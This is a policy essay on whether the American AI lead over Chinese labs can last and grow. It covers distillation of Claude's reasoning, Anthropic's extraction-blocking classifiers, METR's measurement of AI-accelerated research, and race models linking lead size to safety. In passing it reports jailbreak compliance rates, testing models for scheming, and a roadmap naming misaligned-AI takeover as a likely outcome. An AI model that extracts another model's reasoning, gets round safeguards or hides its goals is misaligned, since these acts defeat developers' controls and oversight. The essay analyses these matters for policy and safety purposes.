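Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much distillation has helped them, and the labs may not know precisely either. The most direct measurement comes from an Anthropic experiment described in 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"). A model trained on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

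The full reasoning thus raised the odds of solving a problem by a factor of about 1.6, or roughly 85 points on CAISI's scale. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the difference equals about a month and a half of American progress. This is a loose conversion from a single coding test. The reported figures also don't include a model trained without any of Claude's outputs, so they measure the effect of hiding the reasoning, not the total effect of distillation.

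Stopping distillation completely would add at most about seven months to China's lag, according to a rough estimate based on the compute gap. At twelvefold growth a year, China's compute implies a lag of 9 to 12 months, while the measured lags were 8 months for V4 Pro and 5 for K3. The estimate takes the largest difference, between 12 months and 5, and assumes that distillation accounts for all of it. The limit could be higher if Chinese labs get less out of their chips than the totals suggest, because distillation would then have made up for that as well.

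scaling01 noticed that since roughly August to October 2025, Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. Distillation is one possible reason. scaling01 also lists others: the leaders show everyone which direction works, the index tests skills that labs can easily train for, and the calculation covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may just have been lucky.

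Events in the autumn provide a rough test of whether distillation was important. On 12 October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%. The American lead on the index then grew by six points between late October and early December. One source in The Business Times partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's flagship was stalling too. This is what one would expect if distillation had been important. But six weeks is short, the increase came from a single American release, and the new rule on rented chips took effect midway through.

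### Stolen weights, papers and staff

Theft of a model's weights would close the gap fastest. A model as large as K3, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would need chips only to run the model, and could distill it using its full output probabilities. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier American model. If one did, the lag would fall almost to zero and then grow again, because the thief couldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model.

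Research secrets can help a lab build its next model. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, mostly legally. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead research at its Seed lab, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Such researchers know which ideas failed, so their new labs can save compute by not trying them again. Restricting these moves would be risky for the United States because American labs employ many researchers from China.

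Releasing a new product helps rivals even when the company keeps its methods secret, because it shows them what is possible and what to aim for. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought America was at least three years ahead when ChatGPT came out. Chow attributes the later narrowing of the gap to better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following".

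Chinese labs can also use American models as research assistants, for example to write code for experiments. Anthropic treats this as a separate problem from distillation. It is probably harder to stop, because a researcher asking for help with code looks like any other programmer, while distillers send large volumes of repetitive prompts. But Chinese labs are becoming less dependent on this help. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs an experiment.

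### Detection and shared intelligence

In autumn 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards that limit access to Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. Classifiers screen for and block attempts to extract the reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits or a ban. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the amount of extracted reasoning is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

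Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the real reduction may be smaller. A 90% cut in data may also reduce what distillers learn by less than 90%, since they can keep the most useful examples. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained on summaries still solved 72% of the problems.

The safeguards cost Anthropic revenue, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. Some developers had to change their software. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, customers have also paid for blocked requests.

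A company that adopts these defences alone may only send distillers to its competitors, so Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar ones. According to Fudan University, American companies already cooperate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Alper and Khanna report in *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* that a White House memo in April promised to share information with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Sharing information costs much less than turning away customers, but its value depends on whether competitors act on it.

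### Laws and sanctions

Existing law gives American companies limited protection. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune, and experts quoted by Shen noted that a model's outputs are not copyrighted. Anthropic can accuse distillers of breaking its terms of service and its ban on Chinese use, but enforcing a contract against a company in China is difficult. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop large, coordinated campaigns.

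The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add penalties for distillation attacks. It would require the government to assess the attacks, publish a list of the attackers and authorise sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Washington to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation wants changes first so that the law doesn't discourage legitimate research. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for measures that address the link between distillation and chips, since labs need advanced chips to distill on a large scale.

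The Commerce Department could also put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting to them. *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) cites an official who described talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had listed no lab for distillation by mid-October. It also cites comments by David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggesting that companies' own defences made government action less urgent.

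Washington has economic and diplomatic reasons to hesitate before blacklisting Chinese AI companies. TechRadar reported that the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and expected a listing to anger American companies that use its cheap models. China's Commerce Ministry claimed that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. Blacklisting Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it wouldn't undo the release of K3's weights, which are already public.

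Critics also find it hypocritical for American labs to call distillation theft when the labs trained on other people's books, websites and code without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) asked in February where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic can answer that distillers opened fraudulent accounts and broke terms they had accepted. It can also argue that a model's answers can help a direct competitor replace that model, though authors also worry about models that compete with them.

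The objection affects what kind of law would be workable, not how much distillation narrows the lead. A law against fraudulent access would mostly hit the campaigns that Anthropic describes. A broad ban on learning from another company's outputs could also hit universities and American startups. American labs would find such a ban awkward to defend while arguing that their own training on other people's work is legal.

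### Withholding the best models

Distillers need a model's answers to copy it, so the surest defence is not to release the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, though mainly because of the damage it could do to other people's software. But a company that withholds its best models loses revenue it would have spent on its next chips, and its customers are left with weaker models. The United States could then extend its lead in capability while falling behind in adoption at home and sales abroad.

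Withholding also limits how close a pure imitator can get. The imitator's lag at release is at least the time the leader keeps its model to itself plus the time the imitator then takes to collect the model's answers, train its own model and release it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview two months before any publicly available model reached the announced model's level, so the first period was about two months. If the White House is right about K3, Moonshot made some use of Fable 5 within 37 days, so the second could be little more than one month. With those delays, even a follower that copied perfectly would be about three months behind.

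Copying is rarely perfect. K3 was still five points behind the American leader on Epoch's index when it came out. To keep a perfect imitator 12 months behind by secrecy alone, American companies would have to withhold every new model for about 11 months and go without almost a year of sales.

A follower that only imitates always lags, because it can't copy a model before the model exists. If it also does its own research, it can surpass the leader on some tasks, as K3 did when it beat Fable 5 at building web pages. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can surpass that model through further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Overtaking the leader in every area is much harder and would take compute that Chinese labs lack.

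Only about the first three months of a 12-to-24-month lead are therefore safe from imitation. The rest lasts only as long as American defences work or copying remains imperfect.

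## Whether automated AI research makes a lead grow

Copying would threaten American companies less if their lead grew by itself. Anthropic expects automated AI research to make the lead grow by tightening the loop in which more chips lead to better methods and models.

This explains why progress might speed up, but not why China's lag, measured in months, should grow. Chinese models are improving too, and Chinese labs can use them for research.

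### A wider gap and a longer lag

Suppose a Chinese lab follows the same path as an American lab, six months later. If the American lab's models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, the Chinese lab is 7 points behind. Automated research then doubles the American lab's pace to 28 points a year, and six months later the gap is 14 points. By then the Chinese lab has reached the level at which the American lab sped up, so it speeds up too. The American lead has doubled in points but is still six months.

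The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader to make the same progress. Suppose that the Chinese lab needs six months to reach today's American level and then advances half as fast as the American lab did from that point. It then needs another 24 months to match the American lab's first year of progress, so it finishes in month 30, 18 months after the American lab. Its forward-looking lag, the time it needs to reach the American lab's current level, has tripled from six months to 18. At the end of the first year, its backward-looking lag, the time since the American lab was at the Chinese lab's current level, is only nine months.

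If the leader covers the ground *a* times as fast as the follower, the forward-looking lag after T months is

L + (a − 1)T

where L is the lag at the start. To turn a six-month lag into one of 12 to 24 months within a year, American labs would have to advance 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as Chinese ones.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

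METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. Scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

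When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a national lead, which depends on the best model from any American company. If Chinese labs did not speed up, a six-month lag would grow after a year to about 11 months with a speed-up of 1.4, or about 17 months with a speed-up of 1.9.

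METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it seems to think its rivals could still learn a lot from its methods.

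Part of the speed-up may have been a single jump, which would widen the gap once rather than keep widening it as a steeper trend would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a step at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which also fits well.

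In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, citing expected rather than observed progress.

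Individual researchers' productivity may have risen more than the pace at which their models improve. Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

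OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

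Loss could have fallen seven times faster without OpenAI's research becoming seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and unused compute within a few months. OpenAI could not repeat such a recovery every year.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) stressed when he published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The sudden change in loss also doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's similar index. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they make use of writing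 several tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures").

AI has therefore probably sped up research at one leading American company by a factor of between slightly more than one and three. Whether the lead grows also depends on how fast Chinese labs make the same advances.

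### The lag so far

Epoch AI's scores show how long Chinese labs took to match each American record set since reasoning models appeared. These lags should lengthen if the lead compounds.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
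| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | none by 1 September | over 5.9 |

The lags show no trend. The first five and the next five both average 6.5 months. Single rows are unreliable because the scores have margins of error of two or three points, but if the lead had begun to compound in 2025, the later lags should be somewhat longer. The table is weaker evidence about 2026, when METR thinks AI became the main cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. By 1 September, Chinese labs had not matched any American record set after February, and they are not known to have matched Mythos Preview since.

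An earlier acceleration did not lengthen the lag either. Since September 2024, the American record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Chinese labs had needed 18 months to match GPT-4 before that, but they matched the first reasoning model on the list in just over four months. Epoch AI notes that several changes in training coincided at that time and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration. The precedent is also imperfect because the acceleration came largely from an idea that rivals could copy, whereas Anthropic expects the next one to come from AI systems that rivals don't have.

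### How chips could lengthen the lag

Anthropic's best reason for expecting Chinese labs to be slower is their shortage of chips. With an 11-to-1 American advantage in chips, the earlier formula gives a lag of 21 months if both sides' chip supplies quadruple every year. The lag falls to 12 months if better methods also triple what each chip can do every year.

The 12-month lag assumes that Chinese labs learn every American method immediately. If they have to discover every method through their own experiments, they will have run only as many experiments as American labs had 21 months earlier. Their methods will then be as far behind as their stock of chips, making their overall lag 21 months. In this example, compounding adds nine months to the lead, bringing it close to the top of Anthropic's range.

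But the lag does not keep growing, even with automated research, because automated researchers run on chips. China could run the same number of them, at the same quality, as the United States could 21 months earlier. The lag can exceed 21 months only if the US advantage in chips grows.

Chinese labs are closer than this today, probably in part because they copy. In the example, a lab six months behind has 5.5 times fewer chips than its American rivals had at the same level. If copying suddenly stopped, the lab would advance more slowly than they did. Its lag would lengthen for several years, making the American lead appear to grow by itself, before levelling off.

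### Intelligence explosions and national leads

Economists and AI researchers have studied whether automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In many of their models the answer depends on a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

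r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If inputs double in a year and efficiency triples, r is about 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2). Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which leads to r further doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows, and the acceleration dies out.

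Past data may overstate r because some methods work much better in large training runs. In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might have been only 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is the right one for an explosion, because the company would not have time to add many chips. If research inputs double every year, using that figure would lower r from 1.7 to 1.3. Davidson expects the real effect to be small.

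Methods whose efficiency gains grow with scale favour the country with larger training runs. A published method that quadruples efficiency at the scale of American training runs might do much less for a Chinese lab with a smaller cluster.

An explosion would also turn the same lead in months into a larger gap in output. Suppose two economies follow the same path and one is six months ahead. The leader's economy is 1.4 times as large if output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. One country could therefore outgrow all the others while its lead in months stayed the same. In Davidson's illustration, progress shoots upward within five to eight months of full automation when r is above 1. A country 12 months ahead could go through the whole explosion before its rival had automated its research, but a country three months ahead could not.

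The leader might also use its larger economy to buy more chips, which would make the lag grow. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten semiconductor research as well. But new factories and power plants still take years to build, so this effect is more likely to matter in the 2030s than in 2028.

### What could stop the lead from growing

Experiments still take chips and time, however quickly AI can propose them. If half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, even an infinitely fast assistant can only double its speed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the details. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow China more than the United States, so it could lengthen the American lead in months even while preventing an intelligence explosion.

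Diminishing returns would help the follower. If American labs run out of easy improvements first, Chinese labs can still make the easy improvements that American labs have already found. The lead would then shrink even if American research remained heavily automated.

Imitation also helps labs that are behind, and a large share of recent progress comes from stages that are easier to imitate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their ECI scores still rose, about half as fast as the open-weight record. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining, and distillation is most useful for that half. If Chinese labs need three months to copy a model, doubling the speed of American progress doubles the gap in ability but leaves the lag at three months.

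Chinese labs will also automate their own research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead research at the company by mid-2027. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, they would reach the same level between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2028. Chinese labs would then get a similar speed-up if they had enough chips to run the models. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the level of American models in February, so Moonshot may have some of the AI help that Anthropic had early in the year. No outside evaluator is known to have studied a Chinese lab the way METR studied Anthropic.

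### What a self-sustaining lead would look like by 2028

For the American lead to grow, the forward-looking lag, or the time until a Chinese model matches an American record, would have to lengthen from one record to the next. It averaged 6.5 months for records up to February 2026, and might rise to 10 months for records set in late 2026 and 14 months for those set in mid-2027. Evaluators could not observe the 14-month lag until autumn 2028. They could not confirm a 24-month lag for any model released after 2026 until 2029, though they could rule one out earlier if a Chinese model caught up.

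Why the lag grows matters as much as whether it grows. If it grows in 2027 because Washington has cut off rented chips and companies have blocked distillation, the lead depends on those restrictions. A better test of whether automated research widens the lead would be whether the lag keeps growing while the controls and the ratio of chips stay about the same. The lag would also have to lengthen again after Chinese labs shortened it by buying a large batch of chips or copying an important method.

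Evaluators would also need to compare how much automation helps each side at the same level of capability. If a model as good as Mythos Preview speeds up Moonshot's research as much as the original sped up Anthropic's, automation widens the capability gap but doesn't lengthen the time lag. If Moonshot gains much less, automation is adding to the lead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure even in public models. The comparison would also require Chinese labs to let outsiders see their internal data.

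## Lead size and the safe release of models

A longer lead would give American companies time, and Anthropic expects them to use some of it for safety. Anthropic also thinks near-parity would rush companies into releases and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would take time and money away from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Officials might accept a 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

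Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show a difference in precautions, but they don't show that close competition caused it, because the American labs were in the same race and their models refused far more often.

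### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead could affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

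A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the team's enmity, which is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its margin Δ over the second team:

s = Δ / e

If Δ is larger than e, the leader chooses complete safety. The formula follows from the second team's options. That team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the second team still prefers to lose.

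Suppose that e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would be higher than the 0.25 it would get by losing. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 reduces it to zero. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

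Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the leads that could arise by chance. For two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster if e is 1 and a 42% chance if e is 0.5. With five teams and an e of 1, the chance is 83%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be on their own.

The model's Δ can be converted into months. If complete safety would delay the leader by a year, a 12-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 1 and a three-month lead to 0.25. With an e of 0.5, a three-month lead leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and six months are enough for complete safety. With an e of 1, the leader needs the full year. A longer lead adds no safety in either case. But if complete safety would delay the leader by four years, even a 24-month lead leaves a 50% chance of disaster when e is 1. Anthropic's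 claim therefore depends on how long safety work takes, which nobody knows.

### Later models

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that can see how close the race is knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, so by this reasoning public benchmarks would do harm.

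*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its model, companies watch each other and can respond, so each may agree to go slowly as long as the other does. The longer a company can hide its best AI models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so their teams have no such agreement to break.

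*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some support to Anthropic. In its model, two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium, and racing helps a country most when the contest is close. If racing multiplies a country's odds of winning by 2.7 when its rival holds back, its chance of winning an even contest rises from 50% to 73%. A frontrunner that already has a 95% chance gains only three percentage points for the same loss of safety. A clear leader therefore has less reason to race than a country in an even contest. It also has less reason than the country behind it, which could raise its chance from 5% to about 12%.

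### Plans for leads of different lengths

Some safety researchers have planned for particular lead times. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of slow, controlled development.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
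- In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months.
- In Plan D, the company's leaders offer little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute.

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes would be enough for Plan B. The measured lag of Chinese models in 2026 fits Plan C, but a company following Plan C also has to stay ahead of its American rivals.

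*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft strategy for Plan C, describes how a company could use a lead of one to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models until they could take over AI research and safety research. It then stops improving their general abilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It waits this long to pause because stronger models can do more safety research per month. Finally, it hands this research over to the models, with some lead left so that they don't have to rush.

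With a three-month lead, the pause might last two months. The company could test for scheming, in which a model hides its real goals, and retrain the model once or twice, but it would have little time to find out why a fix worked. With a two-year lead, it could also pause at an earlier stage, compare several methods, let outsiders check the results and develop technology for verifying an international agreement. Two years would still be too short for some of the alternatives in the roadmap. One is to simulate human brains on computers so that human minds could supervise AI at its own speed. That might take three to five years, even with powerful AI and huge investment.

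The roadmap also covers a case in which American labs could slow down and lose almost none of their lead. If Chinese labs advance mainly by obtaining American models and methods, they slow down whenever American labs do. Better defences against copying would lengthen the American lead, but a pause would then lose more of it, because Chinese labs would be advancing through their own work.

The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome with a lead this short, even if a responsible company follows the plan.

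Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a way to put rough numbers on the value of time. His model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If all the companies pause for L months at the start but continue their safety research, the cumulative hazard H is

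H = 0.027(1 − e^(−0.086L)) + 1.386e^(−0.086L)

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The first term is the danger from existing models during the pause. The second is the danger afterwards, which falls by about 8% for every month of extra research. Gan uses the formula for a 12-month pause, and the table applies it to other lengths and to a lower starting risk that he also considers.

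| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe if it is 75% without a pause | Chance of catastrophe if it is 25% without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 20% |
| 6 months | 57% | 16% |
| 12 months | 40% | 10% |
| 24 months | 18% | 4% |

The table's numbers are based on a judgement, not measurements. Gan chose the 8% so that a one-year pause would match the AI Futures Project's view that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and the table shows what that view implies for other leads. By this estimate, a three-month lead has some value, but a two-year lead has about six times as much. If safety research depends on access to the strongest models, as the roadmap says, an early pause would help less.

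### How companies have behaved

Competition around ChatGPT pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards, according to a Center for a New American Security study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The competitors that mattered were American, and Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 and early 2024. If a large national lead made companies careful, they should have been most careful then.

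In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that critics had cited this decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". When Anthropic made the decision, the best Chinese model was about six or seven months behind on the ECI, and OpenAI set a new American record that same month. A company that paused alone would have lost ground to OpenAI long before China caught up. The decision supports Anthropic's view that competition weakens safety commitments, but a longer lead over China would not have removed the competition from OpenAI.

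Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. The American lead was still only several months, so companies can still hold back a model when the lead is small, if the danger is obvious and immediate.

Governments that are behind don't always put off regulation. China began requiring security assessments for generative AI in 2023, when its models were far behind American ones. According to Abiri, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. But they were also enforcing political censorship, and they had dropped a stricter licensing system from their draft rules to help Chinese companies.

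### Government control over releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their most powerful models, up to 30 days before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that the previous version had allowed 90 days, and quoted Politico's description of the change as a victory for the industry. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared the voluntary review to a mandatory Biden-era one that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

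*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had shared the details of the framework only with selected companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them, but according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether 30 days are enough, and they don't know what happens if a model does badly.

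The government soon used much stronger powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The official concern was apparently cyber security. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

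One of the two was Claude Fable 5. Its withdrawal explains why scaling01 dates the launch to 9 June, while the Moonshot employee Randy Xian dates it to 1 July.

The visible gap between American and Chinese models hardly changed during those 19 days. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI, compared with 161.8 for the model that led in May. Without Fable 5, the American advantage over Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was about eight points instead of nine. China's backward-looking lag stayed the same because it depends on the release dates of earlier American models.

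The effect could have been much larger two weeks later. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare. If neither American model had been available, Kimi K3 would have topped the index, even though American companies had better models.

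A company that holds back a release loses sales, but it can still use the model internally and train the next one. A 30-day review therefore shortens the real lead less than the visible one. Thirty days is about a fifth of K3's five-month lag in July, but only 4% to 8% of a 12-to-24-month lead. This supports Anthropic's claim that officials would find careful testing easier to accept with a larger lead. The June withdrawal is weaker evidence about safety because the directive was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, not to allow time for testing.

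### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the idea that a country should weaken its safety rules to get ahead in AI and restore them once its lead is secure. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only under three conditions, all of which he disputes: the lead lasts, the rules would have slowed companies down substantially, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys.

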